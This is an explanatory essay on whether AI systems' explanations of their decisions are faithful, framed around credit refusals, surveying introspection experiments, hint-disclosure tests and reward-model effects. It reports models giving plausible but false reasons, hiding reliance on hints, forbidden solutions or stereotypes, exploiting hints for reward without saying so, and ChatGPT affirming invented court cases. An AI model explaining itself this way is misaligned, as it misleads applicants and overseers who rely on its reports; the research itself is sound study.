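# Asking an automated system why it decided: whether its explanations are faithful, and what consumer credit law requires

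## What it means to ask an automated system for its reasons

When a lender refuses a loan, the applicant can ask why. Usually, a computer system has calculated a score from the application and the credit file, and the lender has compared that score with a cut-off. The applicant gets a sentence or a short list of reasons, such as too many recent inquiries or too short a credit history. Someone who asks a chatbot to explain a surprising answer also gets a few sentences. In both cases, the explanation is much simpler than the computation behind the result, and it may or may not match that computation. US law requires lenders to send refused applicants an adverse action notice with the principal reasons for the decision.

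### Scorecards, learned models and language models

A points scorecard is the simplest system a lender can use. It uses a fixed table to assign points to each of a handful of features, then adds the points up. A feature is one input to a model, such as the share of a credit limit in use. The scorecard is additive because the points for one feature do not depend on any other feature. Anyone who has the table and the applicant's file can redo the sum by hand and see which features earned few points.

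Creditors have long used scorecards and other simple algorithms, and have more recently adopted machine-learning models (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026, *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*). A program fits such a model to records of past loans. One common type adds up the outputs of several hundred small decision trees to produce a score. In this type, the effect of one feature can depend on the values of others. For example, a credit card close to its limit may matter a great deal for someone who opened a first account last year and hardly at all for someone with twenty years of payments. The lender's computer still stores the complete formula, but it is too long for a person to follow.

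A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of writing to produce text piece by piece. A lender can give it a whole file, including letters and bank statements, and ask for a decision in words. There is no table of points to consult, but the model can write about its own decision. A reasoning trace is the text a language model writes before its answer. A self-explanation is the model's own statement of why it gave an output.

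On a scorecard, the sum explains the score. A learned model or a language model needs a post-hoc explanation, which is an account of a decision that the same system or a separate method produces afterwards. Post-hoc explanations include self-explanations written after the answer; attributions, which give each feature a number for its contribution to the output; and counterfactual explanations, which state a change to the input that would have produced a different decision. A lender does not always need a complex model that has to be explained afterwards. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018) cites evidence that simple models, including point systems, can be as accurate as complex ones in some domains.

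### Plausible and faithful explanations

An explanation is plausible if it convinces the reader and faithful if it accurately represents what drove the system's output in the given case. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, gave this distinction its usual form, building on work by Herman and by Wiegreffe and Pinter, because they saw researchers conflating the two properties. They imagine a judge who sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, with an explanation the judge takes to be the program's actual reasoning. If the explanation is unfaithful, it is worse for it to be convincing than unconvincing.

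An automated system's explanation can be plausible without being faithful. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which Lindsey and colleagues traced the internal computation of the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. Part of the computation worked like a lookup table for sums of roughly that size (something near 36 plus something near 60), while other parts calculated. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it wrote that it had added digit by digit and carried. Few readers would doubt this explanation, since schools teach addition that way, but it did not match the computation the researchers had traced.

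Conversely, an explanation can be faithful but uninformative to the person who receives it. A lender using a credit model made of 500 trees could give an applicant a printout of the branch the application followed in each tree and the number at the end of that branch. The 500 numbers would add up exactly to the score and the printout would be accurate, but the applicant would learn almost nothing from it. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) say in *From Plausible to Actionable* that the most faithful explanations are often the least accessible to people without technical training.

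Jacovi and Goldberg argue that readers cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful by looking at it, since anyone able to check it against the model's reasoning would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. An explanation can also be useful without being faithful. They imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words whenever its answer is right and random punctuation marks whenever its answer is wrong. People who use it will make better decisions, because sensible-looking highlights go with correct answers, but the highlights reveal nothing about how the system reached those answers.

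### Leaving something out and getting something wrong

An explanation short enough to read has to leave something out. Jacovi and Goldberg treat every explanation as an approximation that "by definition loses information", and they expect every method to give explanations that diverge from the system's reasoning on some inputs. They conclude that researchers should measure how faithful a method is, rather than reject it because of a single counter-example.

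Leaving out a reason is a different fault from giving a false one. In *Too much, too little, or just right?*, a study of explanations for a recommender system, Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013) separately varied soundness, or how far an explanation is correct, and completeness, or how far it covers all the underlying causes. *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018) describes soundness as "nothing but the truth" and completeness as "the whole truth". If a past missed payment and a run of recent inquiries both raised an applicant's risk score, a letter that mentions only the missed payment is sound but incomplete. A letter that gives low income as the reason, when the model has no income feature, is unsound, and the applicant may spend a year fixing the wrong thing.

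Omission can still do harm. According to *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a survey of research on how people explain things, participants in the recommender study liked sound but incomplete explanations least and asked for more clarification of them. Complete but less sound explanations improved participants' understanding of the system more, although participants trusted those explanations less. The study was small and qualitative, with little at stake, and a person deciding which debt to pay off first might well value soundness more.

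In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue that a language model's computation is spread across many parts working at once, so any step-by-step account in words has to compress it. They therefore think an explanation can be incomplete without being unfaithful. Barez and colleagues, who are much more sceptical of reasoning traces, agree that a faithful account need not state every computation, but they require it to identify all the causally important factors and describe correctly how those factors relate. The two groups disagree mostly about which omissions matter.

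The addition example is hard to place on this line. Barez and colleagues classify it as a latent shortcut, a type of failure they summarize as "lossy, not false". That seems generous, because the model's statement described a particular procedure. If the traced computation contained no carrying step, the statement was false as well as incomplete.

Whether an omission misleads also depends on how the reader interprets the explanation. Shanklin and colleagues point out that a bare list of features is ambiguous. A reader could take it to mean that the decision depended on those features, or that those features would have been enough to produce the decision by themselves. The same list can be accurate on the first reading and inaccurate on the second. If the list is headed "principal reasons", a reader will assume that no weightier reason is missing.

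### People who explain their own choices

Psychologists found a similar problem in people long before language models existed. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) laid out four identical pairs of nylon stockings and asked 52 passers-by which pair was of the best quality. The passers-by preferred the right-most pair to the left-most by almost four to one. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when asked about it directly, virtually everyone denied that it had affected their choice.

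Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people in this situation report what they judge to be a plausible cause of such a choice, without consulting any memory of how they decided. The best evidence came from an experiment by Nisbett and Bellows, in which participants read a job applicant's file, rated the applicant, and then said how much details such as her good looks or a spilled cup of coffee had influenced each rating. Outsiders who had only a summary of the details guessed how such details would influence their own ratings. The two groups' answers correlated between 0.77 and 0.99. Both groups were accurate about ratings of intelligence, where common sense about causes is right. For ratings of how likeable, sympathetic or flexible the applicant seemed, the participants' reports bore almost no relation to the true effects. A correct report therefore doesn't prove self-knowledge unless it is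 more accurate than an informed outsider's guess.

Smith and Miller objected to the study in 1978, according to *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026). They argued that Nisbett and Wilson had compared individual reports with effects measured across groups, and that this comparison cannot establish what any one person knew. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that the position of the stockings caused the decision process but was not part of it, so failing to name it is weak evidence about introspection. Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged that some participants may have correctly named a different and more important cause, or denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly.

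The strongest correction to Nisbett and Wilson comes from experiments. *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) reports five studies with 1,144 people. Participants made 100 choices between homes to rent or between films, each described by nine attributes, and then reported how much weight they had given each attribute. These reports correlated with the weights estimated from their choices at 0.57 to 0.86 on average, depending on the study, though individual accuracy ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance. Observers who saw all of a participant's choices, and earned money for accuracy, judged the weights less accurately than the participant did. So people do sometimes have the inside knowledge that Nisbett and Wilson doubted, at least when the attributes are laid out in front of them.

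The human evidence implies only that a fluent, confident reason from a language model does not show that the model had access to the process behind its decision. It also suggests a test for such access, which is whether a model's reports about itself are more accurate than an equally informed outsider's predictions. Results so far are mixed. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which a model predicted its own behaviour better than a second model trained on records of that behaviour. In another experiment it describes, models' judgments about grammar matched their own internal probabilities no better than they matched those of other models. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) reports that a model trained to explain itself does so better than other models trained to explain it, even more capable ones. But *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026)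 cautions that such training may simply store facts about the model, which it later retrieves without monitoring anything.

The comparison does not show that language models invent reasons in the way people do. Barez and colleagues, who collect several such parallels, call some of them speculative and warn against treating models as if they had human minds. The comparison has even less bearing on a credit model that produces no explanation of its own. When an attribution for such a model is misleading, the fault lies in the method that computed it, since the model does no introspection. With a machine, unlike a shopper, a researcher can also run the same file again with one entry altered and see whether the output changes, repeating the run if the system's answers vary. Because this measures the effect in the individual case, Smith and Miller's objection loses much of its force.

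### An invented credit model

Real credit models are too large to write out, and lenders rarely publish them. A small invented model lets readers compare an explanation with the whole computation. The amounts below come from an example in Shanklin and colleagues and are in log-odds, the logarithm of the odds that the borrower will default. On that scale, adding 3 points multiplies the odds by about 20.

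| Problem in the applicant's file | Points added to the score |
|---|---|
| Short credit history and high utilization, both present | 4 |
| Short credit history alone, or high utilization alone | 0 |
| Past delinquency | 3 |
| Many recent inquiries | 2.5 |

Utilization is the share of the credit limit in use, a delinquency is a payment the borrower missed, and an inquiry is a record that a lender checked the file after an application for credit. A higher score means higher risk, the reverse of the credit scores that most consumers know. To these amounts add a rule: the lender refuses any applicant who scores above 6. In symbols,

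score = 4 × H × U + 3 × D + 2.5 × Q

where H (short history), U (high utilization), D (delinquency) and Q (many inquiries) each equal 1 if the problem is present and 0 if it is not. The applicant has all four problems, scores 4 + 3 + 2.5 = 9.5, and gets a refusal.

Delinquency and inquiries each add their own points here regardless of what else is in the file, as they would on a scorecard. But the 4 points for history and utilization are added only when the file has both a short history and high utilization. The formula is complete and anyone can read it, but it doesn't specify how to divide those 4 points between the two factors.

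## How a language model answers when asked why

Suppose the lender gives the applicant's file to a language model, instead of the invented credit model, and asks whether to approve the loan. The model produces both its decision and, later, its reasons by generating text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time.

### Two rounds of generation

The software first splits the file and the lender's question into tokens, which the model passes through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token, and it can use the activations of earlier tokens to do this. After the last layer, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. For example, "refuse" might get 70% and "approve" 30%. The software picks one token, often by a weighted random draw, adds it to the text and runs the model again to choose the next one.

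When the applicant asks why, the software adds the question to the end of the text and runs the model again. Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, stresses that this is just another run of the model. The explanation, like the decision, is a string of words computed as a likely response to a request, and the model has no log of the run that produced the decision.

The second run can draw on more than the visible text, though. It uses the same weights, the numbers set in training that determine how the model computes. It also uses the activations for the earlier tokens, which the software usually caches to save time and which the same model could recompute from the same text. So part of the computation that led to "refuse" is still available when the model writes its explanation.

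The model's explanation may not match the computation that produced its decision. Lenders' letters often give a missed payment as the reason for a refusal, so the model may write the same even if the missed payment made no difference in this case. The text also shows only the result of the random draw. If the draw had produced "approve" from the same probabilities, the model would probably have gone on to give reasons for approving.

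Asking for the decision and the explanation in a single message does not make the explanation much more faithful. Sarkar accepts that the request for an explanation can then affect the decision, and may improve it, but argues that the explanation is still not grounded in the mechanism that produced the decision.

In 2023, some New York lawyers filed a brief citing court cases that ChatGPT had invented. According to an Ars Technica report that Sarkar quotes, one of the lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real. It answered that the case was real and could be found in legal databases such as Westlaw and LexisNexis. When the lawyer asked whether the other cases were fake, it answered no. An accurate answer would have been that the model had made up the citations, but the follow-up questions only prompted more text of the same kind.

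### Traces, summaries and later explanations

A user who wants to know how a chatbot reached an answer may see any of three kinds of text, some of which are better evidence than others.

| Text | When it is written | What it could be evidence of |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning trace | Before the answer | Steps that may have affected the answer, because the model computes the answer with the trace in its input |
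| Summary of the trace | After some or all of the trace, often by a second model | The contents of the trace, if the summary is accurate |
| Later explanation | After the answer | What the model produces as a likely reason, and possibly something about its earlier activations |

A reasoning trace can at least affect the decision, because the model produces the trace first. If a trace contains the sentence "the income is too low for this payment", that sentence is part of the model's input when it produces "refuse". The model may still have relied on an entry in the file that is not in the trace, or it may have been going to refuse whatever the trace contained. Researchers can check for both by altering the file or the trace and running the model again.

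Some chatbots show users only a summary of the model's reasoning trace. If the summary doesn't mention the applicant's postcode, the user cannot tell whether the trace mentioned it.

The value of a later explanation depends partly on whether the software has kept the trace. If the trace is still in the conversation, the model can copy its reasons from there, and the explanation may be about as good as the trace. If the software has removed it, the model has to produce reasons from the file and the decision, much like a colleague who had seen only those two documents.

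### How Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59

The addition example described earlier comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), a paper by researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. A single neuron in a language model typically has many unrelated functions, which makes it hard to interpret, so the researchers built a replacement model that approximates the original with 30 million components, many of which respond to something a person can recognize. They then traced which components influenced which others as the model produced an answer. They ran all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 to find out what the components for addition respond to.

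For 36 + 59, the researchers found two routes running in parallel. The approximate route combined a number near 36 with a number near 60 and led to a component for sums near 92. The other route, which used only the last digits, combined a number ending in 6 with a number ending in 9 and led to a component for sums ending in 5. Like many people, the model had memorized the addition table for single digits. Together the two routes give the right answer, since 95 is the number ending in 5 closest to 92.

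When the researchers asked for the sum in one word and then for the method, the model gave the digit-by-digit account already mentioned (6+9=15, carry the 1, 3+5+1=9). They also traced how the model produced the answer 95 in this conversation and found the same components as before, so the different wording had not made it switch methods.

The model's explanation was partly right, because the last digits did matter, but the traced computation has no step that corresponds to carrying the 1 or adding the tens.

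The tracing relies on an imperfect replacement model, so the researchers treat its results as hypotheses to test on the original. They report that the method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published are successes. In this case, a test on a different text gives the tracing some support. The model was completing the year in a journal citation, and the same component for 6 and 9 was active. When the researchers replaced it with the component for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. This is good evidence that the component helps set the last digit, but it doesn't rule out a carrying step that the method missed.

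Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to how the model learned. It learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, but it learned to add because training adjusted its weights towards whatever produced correct answers. Neither process tests whether the explanation matches the method. A model that decides on loans could likewise learn its method from past decisions and its explanations from letters to applicants.

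### Can a model predict itself?

Models may have some access to their own processing even if one of their accounts is false. Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) looked for such access in *Looking Inward* by asking models about their own hypothetical answers. A typical question gave the model a prompt and asked what the second character of its answer would be, or whether it would choose the more wealth-seeking option. The model had to reply without writing out any reasoning.

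The researchers trained each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour. They then trained a second model on the same number of examples of the first model's behaviour, so that both were equally informed about it. On new tasks, Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama's correctly 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o predicted its own behaviour correctly 49.4% of the time, against 36.6% for Llama. Each model predicted itself better than the other model did, so a difference in general ability cannot explain the result.

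In a second experiment, researchers changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on 1,000 answers from another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The training included no questions about GPT-4o itself. Afterwards, GPT-4o's predictions of its own behaviour matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time.

The failures Binder and colleagues found are at least as relevant to explanations as the successes. Models did no better than guessing the most common answer when asked about a long output, such as the main character's name in a story they would write. They also had no advantage over another model in predicting whether a hint or a question such as "Are you sure?" would sway their answers. This was the test closest to asking what influenced an answer. Llama predicted this about itself with 74.5% accuracy, and GPT-4o predicted it about Llama with 76.5%.

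Researchers also disagree about how to interpret the successes. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) points out that two models trained on different data may differ in ways that make each model's behavior easier for that model to predict, without introspection. Binder and colleagues themselves suggest that a model may simulate its answer internally and then read off the second character. *Can LLMs Introspect?* accepts that this would be privileged access, meaning access to something the input alone does not reveal, but does not accept that the model would be monitoring its own states. Either way, this ability would help an applicant little, because a model could correctly predict that it would refuse a file and still give the wrong entry as the reason.

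### Injected concepts

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) tested whether directly changing a model's internal state would also change its reports about that state. He isolated the pattern of activations for a word such as "bread" by recording the activations after a request to talk about bread and subtracting the average for other words. He then told the model that a researcher might inject a "thought" into it, added the pattern to its activations, and asked whether it detected anything. A trial counted as a success only if the model coherently answered yes, named the right concept, and reported the injection before using the word.

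Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best performers, succeeded in about 20% of trials at the most favourable layer and injection strength. When Lindsey injected nothing, the Claude models in public use reported no injected thoughts in 100 trials. Injecting concepts also did not make the model say yes more often to unrelated questions whose answer was no. So at least some of the reports depended on the model's internal state.

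Most trials still failed. In one, the injected concept was "ocean", and the model wrote that it detected no injected thought and that the ocean remained calm. Strong injections produced garbled text. In the successful trials, Lindsey could verify only that the model had detected an injection and named the right concept. He warns that it may have invented other details, such as its description of the thought as "overly intense". When he asked whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the set-up, it seemed aware of the injection in only 2 of 50 trials.

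Another of his experiments is closer to asking for reasons. He showed the model a sentence, asked for the first word that came to mind, and put an unrelated word such as "bread" into its reply. Then he asked whether it had meant to say that. Normally the model said it was an accident. But if he injected the concept of bread into the activations for the earlier sentence, the model more often accepted the word as its own. Injecting an unrelated concept, or injecting bread after the reply, did not have this effect. The model's answer therefore depended on its earlier activations, as an account of a past decision should. But although it had access to this one fact about its earlier processing, it still made up an explanation of why bread had come to mind.

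### Replications in 2026

In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the injection experiment on two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, with 821 concepts. Depending on the layer, Qwen reported an injection in 3.6% to 53.9% of its usable answers but named the right concept in only 1.3% to 13.9%. Neither model reported an injection in the trials without one (30 for Qwen and 50 for Llama). Of the wrong answers Qwen gave when naming a concept, 74.8% were "apple".

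Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models can detect that something is odd without reliably identifying it, and then guess what it is. They compare this to Nisbett and Wilson's account of people. Some of their controls give reason for caution even about the detection. At one setting, Qwen also claimed 29% of the time to feel as though it had hands, although it reported injected thoughts more often.

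In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) tested more directly what a later answer can recover from the cache. They injected a concept into a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model only while it processed the first part of a conversation, whose text they had fixed in advance. They then removed the injection and asked the model about it, so any sign of the concept in its answer had to come from the stored activations.

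With a plain question, the injection raised the probability of a yes only from 0.2% to 0.3%. With an added document on how models might access earlier states, the probability was 39.9% after an injection and 0.8% without one. The signal was strong in the later middle layers and weakened sharply in the last two or three, so the model could answer no even when its activations contained evidence of the injection. The same wording did not help every model, and in Llama 3.3 70B the document cut accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%.

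Their results partly conflict with the view that models detect only that something is odd. When they offered a list of nine concepts, the signals inside the Qwen model picked out "programming" 99.9% of the time and "death" 89% of the time, but never "cats" or "bread". Lederman and Mahowald object that injecting a concept makes it more probable in whatever the model writes next. A model could therefore choose "death" from a list without recognizing it as the injected concept. Until an experiment distinguishes recognition from this effect, the high scores for some concepts are weak evidence of recognition.

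Even detection may be less specific than it looks. *Can LLMs Introspect?* adds a condition in which the researchers wrote in the prompt that the model was obsessed with a certain concept, without changing any activations. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B, which had done well at telling injections from ordinary trials, often reported an injected thought here too. They still failed to tell injections from altered prompts when the researchers offered "the text was manipulated" as a separate option. A general sensitivity to anything unusual would explain both the earlier success and this failure.

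*A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (Rubin, Timmel and colleagues, 2026) suggests that some of these tests may also be easy. The researchers disturbed the activations for one of nine sentences and asked an open model, OLMo 3 32B, which sentence it was. The finished base model was right 89.6% of the time. A simple statistical classifier that read the model's activations was right 99.1% of the time, and it did better than chance even on an untrained network with random weights. Because the disturbance is easy to detect in the activations, a model can find it without any wider view of its own computation. The result was also fragile, since the model's accuracy fell to 37.7% when the researchers disturbed a slightly later layer.

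Other models could give better self-reports. Opus 4.1 dates from 2025, and companies have since released much stronger models. Macar, Yang and colleagues found in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* that detection was strongest after the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. *Training Introspective Behavior* (2025) describes a model with only 7 billion parameters that learned to name briefly injected concepts, including ones absent from its training. But reporting a single artificial disturbance is much simpler than reporting how a short credit history and a high card balance combined to produce a refusal.

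### Three reasons for doubt

Herrewijnen and colleagues give three reasons for calling self-explanations "questionably faithful". The first, from Sarkar, is that a model cannot report on its prediction process if it has no access to information about that process. The experiments with injected concepts are evidence that models have some access, since a later answer can depend on earlier activations. But they do not rule out a weaker claim that is still a serious problem for an applicant, which is that the access is unreliable and nobody reading the explanation can tell whether the model used it.

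Their second reason is that an explanation can be faithful only if it is separate from the decision, and asking a model to explain itself may change what it decides. They cite evidence that asking for explanations affects accuracy. This is a problem for a lender who tests a model without asking for reasons and then uses it with a prompt that asks for them. The objection is weaker when the question comes after the decision, because the decision is already fixed. When the explanation comes first, as in a reasoning trace, it is worth reading because it influences the answer.

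The third reason is that models can give coherent but misleading accounts because of hallucination, bias or sycophancy (the tendency to agree with the user). An applicant who asks "Was it because of my missed payment?" may get a yes only because the question suggested it. This problem would remain even if models had perfect access to their own processing, since they could still give the answer the user seems to expect.

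### Why the explanations sound right

Training gives a language model much more practice at sounding right than at describing itself. The model first learns to predict text, which includes many explanations that people wrote about their own reasoning or about the subject at hand, but none that describe the model's own computation. A model trained on thousands of refusal letters can write a plausible one regardless of what caused the refusal.

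Developers then train the model on preferences. People compare answers, or a second model, called a reward model, scores them as people would, and training makes the preferred kind of answer more likely. Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2025), in *Truthful or Fabricated?*, point out that the judge sees only the text and cannot check an explanation against the computation. If one explanation attributes a refusal to the applicant's debts and another attributes it to the postcode, most judges would prefer the first, even if the second were true.

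Researchers gave Llama 3.1 8B algebra problems in prompts that included a "math book" containing the solution and an instruction not to use the solutions. For comparison, they ran the same problems with an unrelated solution in its place. Including the correct solution raised accuracy by 18.1 percentage points, but the model's explanations hardly ever mentioned it.

The researchers then generated 16 responses to each problem and used a reward model to choose the best. Accuracy rose from 75.2% to 93.6%, while the share of explanations that acknowledged using the forbidden solution fell from 2.7% to 1.7%. Accuracy rose even more when the solution was missing, so the advantage from having it shrank from 18.8 points to 15.0, though it was still large.

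Their second test gives clearer evidence that selecting the answers a reward model prefers can make explanations less faithful. The model was told to avoid stereotypes and had to fill in "his" or "her" in a sentence about someone with a given occupation. Selection by the reward model raised the share of stereotyped answers from 56.7% to 72.4%, and the effect of naming the occupation grew from 7.6 points to 20.9. Acknowledgment of the occupation's role rose only from 23.3% to 30.3%. When Ferreira and colleagues then trained models on the reward models' preferences, the influence of the forbidden information grew in seven of eight comparisons without a matching rise in acknowledgment.

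The models in these tests were small, and their explanations came before their answers. But someone rating an explanation written after the answer can't see any more of the computation than someone rating one written before it. Herrewijnen and colleagues cite studies in which people often found a model's explanation of its own answer persuasive even when the answer was wrong.

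## Tests of whether an explanation names what changed the answer

A researcher can test a language model's explanation by changing one thing in the input and running the model again. If the decision changes, a faithful explanation should mention the thing that was changed. Suppose a model refuses a loan application but approves a copy whose only difference is more formal English. If neither explanation mentions the writing style, both omit a factor that changed the decision. The test needs only the model's inputs and outputs, so outsiders can use it on a commercial chatbot without seeing its internals.

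### Counting changes and mentions

Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, state the test formally. A model receives an input X and produces a decision Y and an explanation Z. The researcher inserts a single factor Δ, such as a word, to make a new input X′, and the model produces a new decision Y′ and a new explanation Z′. Two values describe the result:

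influence = 1 if Y′ differs from Y, otherwise 0

mention = 1 if Z′ mentions Δ, otherwise 0

The explanation passes if the two values are equal. In one example, the model reads that Jordan stayed late at the office to finish a colleague's report, and answers that Jordan wanted to be helpful. The researcher inserts the word "secretly". If the model then answers that Jordan wanted to take credit, its explanation passes if it cites the secrecy and fails if it still cites generosity.

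The table below gives invented results for three models. A lender adds one sentence, such as a note that the applicant has moved house, to each of 200 loan files. The additions change 40 of each model's 200 decisions.

| Model | Changed the decision, mentioned (a) | Changed the decision, omitted (b) | No change, mentioned (c) | No change, omitted (d) | Disclosure rate | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
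| A | 10 | 30 | 16 | 144 | 25% | 0.18 |
| B | 32 | 8 | 128 | 32 | 80% | 0 |
| C | 30 | 10 | 16 | 144 | 75% | 0.62 |

The disclosure rate is a / (a + b), the share of influential additions that the explanations mention. Model A's explanations omit 30 of the 40 influential additions and mention 16 that had no influence. Model B has the highest disclosure rate, but its explanations mention 80% of additions whether or not they changed a decision, so they give no information about which ones did.

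Cheah and colleagues therefore use a measure called Phi-CCT, which is the correlation between influence and mention over all the cases:

correlation = (a × d − b × c) / √((a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d))

One measure of faithfulness is 1 if a model's explanations mention added words exactly when those words change its decision, and 0 if the mentions are unrelated to the words' influence. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (2025) introduced the measure and proved that a model cannot expect to score above zero without information about which words matter. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B scored close to zero until Cheah and colleagues trained them to disclose influential factors.

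An explanation can mention a harmless factor without giving it as a reason. Cheah and colleagues count a mention whenever a form of the inserted word appears, so they would count an explanation that said the house move made no difference. Their method also misses paraphrases.

A test that records only whether the decision changes is also crude. In the invented credit model from earlier, the applicant scores 9.5 and the lender refuses anyone above 6. Removing the past delinquency lowers the score to 6.5, still a refusal, so the test would treat the delinquency as having no influence, although it added 3 points, and would mark down an explanation that cited it. *The Probabilities Also Matter* (2024) proposes measuring how far the probabilities of the possible answers move, then checking whether explanations mention factors with large effects more often than factors with small ones. According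 to *Verbosity Tradeoffs*, the simpler yes-or-no measure predicts most of the variation in this finer one. The difference between them will matter most for applicants with several problems at once.

### Hints planted in quiz questions

Most published disclosure rates come from multiple-choice questions to which researchers have added a hint. Turpin and colleagues began this line of work in 2023. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) recounts that they added biasing features to prompts, for example by attributing an answer to an authority or by arranging the answers in the worked examples so that their positions formed a pattern. The features shifted the models' answers, but the explanations never mentioned them.

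Anthropic's 2025 paper *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* added six types of hint to questions from two standard tests of academic knowledge. Young reports that when a hint changed a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet disclosed the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Training that rewarded correct answers raised disclosure only modestly before the gains levelled off. Models that learned in training to exploit hints for reward disclosed this in under 2% of cases.

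Young then tested similar hints on 12 newer or comparable open models. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and again with each of six hints, all pointing to the same wrong answer. In 10,276 runs the model switched to that answer. Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning traces from these runs disclosed that the tested model had relied on the hint. It found that 69.7% did, ranging from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The number of parameters a model used explained almost none of the difference between models.

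| What the hint told the model | Share disclosed in the trace |
|---|---|
| It had chosen this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believed this was the answer | 53.9% |
| Tags attached to the question gave this as the answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expected this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone had obtained this answer from the key without permission | 79.4% |

These rates are higher than those of 2025, but they are not good evidence that models have become more likely to disclose hints. Young's score for DeepSeek-R1 was 74.8%, nearly twice Anthropic's figure for a model of the same name. Young suggests that more explicit hints, updates to the model and a broader definition of disclosure explain the difference. A second method of judging the same 10,276 runs gave an overall rate of 82.6% and ranked the models differently. Qwen3.5-27B came seventh of the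 12 models with one method and first with the other.

A user who sees only the final answer learns much less. A keyword search found a mention of the hint in about 87.5% of traces but only 28.6% of final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, it found one in 93.0% of traces and no final answers. Young concludes that models suppress what they have recognized, but the prompt asked the models only to select an answer, so some final answers may have contained little explanation to search.

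A lender's model would find most of its information in documents, while most of these hints are in the question itself. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested whether the location matters in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies*. They gave 15 open models questions on which a user's preferences, such as liberal or conservative politics, could influence the answer. The preferences appeared either in the user's message or in material returned by a software tool, and were either summarised plainly or had to be inferred from something like a set of emails. The researchers counted how many of the answers that matched the preference had a trace that recorded a decision to tailor the answer.

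For all 15 models, this rate was lower when the information came through a tool, and also when the model had to infer it. The gap between the two locations ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1 32B. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably close this gap. The absolute rates need some caution because only 43% to 58% of answers matched the preference, and some of these may have matched by chance, in which case there was no decision to record. Still, the comparison suggests that a model is least likely to disclose an influence that it has inferred from papers in a file.

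### Changing the facts in a realistic question

A model might treat planted hints differently from facts that belong in the question. Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, changed those facts instead. In one example, GPT-3.5 had to say who was better qualified to be a nurse, a 54-year-old man or a 26-year-old woman, each described with a couple of good qualities. It chose the woman in 74% of 100 trials. When the researchers swapped only the genders, it chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations often cited age and personal qualities but never gender.

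To do this systematically, they had GPT-4o list the concepts in each question, such as the people's ages or what they were doing, and rewrite the question with one concept removed or replaced. They collected 50 answers, with explanations, to each version and used them to estimate two numbers for each concept.

The causal effect measures how far the edits shift the probabilities of the possible answers. The researchers used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if the probabilities stay the same. With natural logarithms, a shift from 70% "refuse" and 30% "approve" to an even split gives a divergence of 0.09, and a shift to 20% and 80% gives 0.53. The explanation-implied effect is the share of explanations that present the concept as an influence. The faithfulness score for a question is the correlation between the two effects across its concepts, so it is high if explanations often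 cite the concepts with large causal effects and rarely cite the others. Because each question has few concepts, the researchers used a statistical model that pools information across questions.

They tested three models on 30 questions from a social-bias task and 30 from medical licensing exams. In the social-bias questions, adapted from Turpin and colleagues, the model must choose between two people on weak evidence, so if it chooses by stereotype, it can cite that evidence as a more respectable reason.

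| Model | Social-bias questions (90% interval) | Medical questions (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 (0.42 to 1.00) | 0.50 (0.18 to 0.77) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 (0.28 to 0.91) | 0.30 (0.01 to 0.59) |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 (0.24 to 0.86) | 0.34 (0.05 to 0.65) |

The intervals overlap so much that the ranking of these older models is uncertain. The individual questions are more informative. In one, GPT-4o was asked who was generally incompetent: a rich man checking the oven temperature for a bake sale or a low-income man asking for help with measurements. It almost always answered that this could not be determined. In its explanations, it always cited what the men were doing, which had an effect of 0.03, and never their wealth, which had an effect of 0.64. When the researchers removed the references to wealth, GPT-4o often picked the man who had asked for help.

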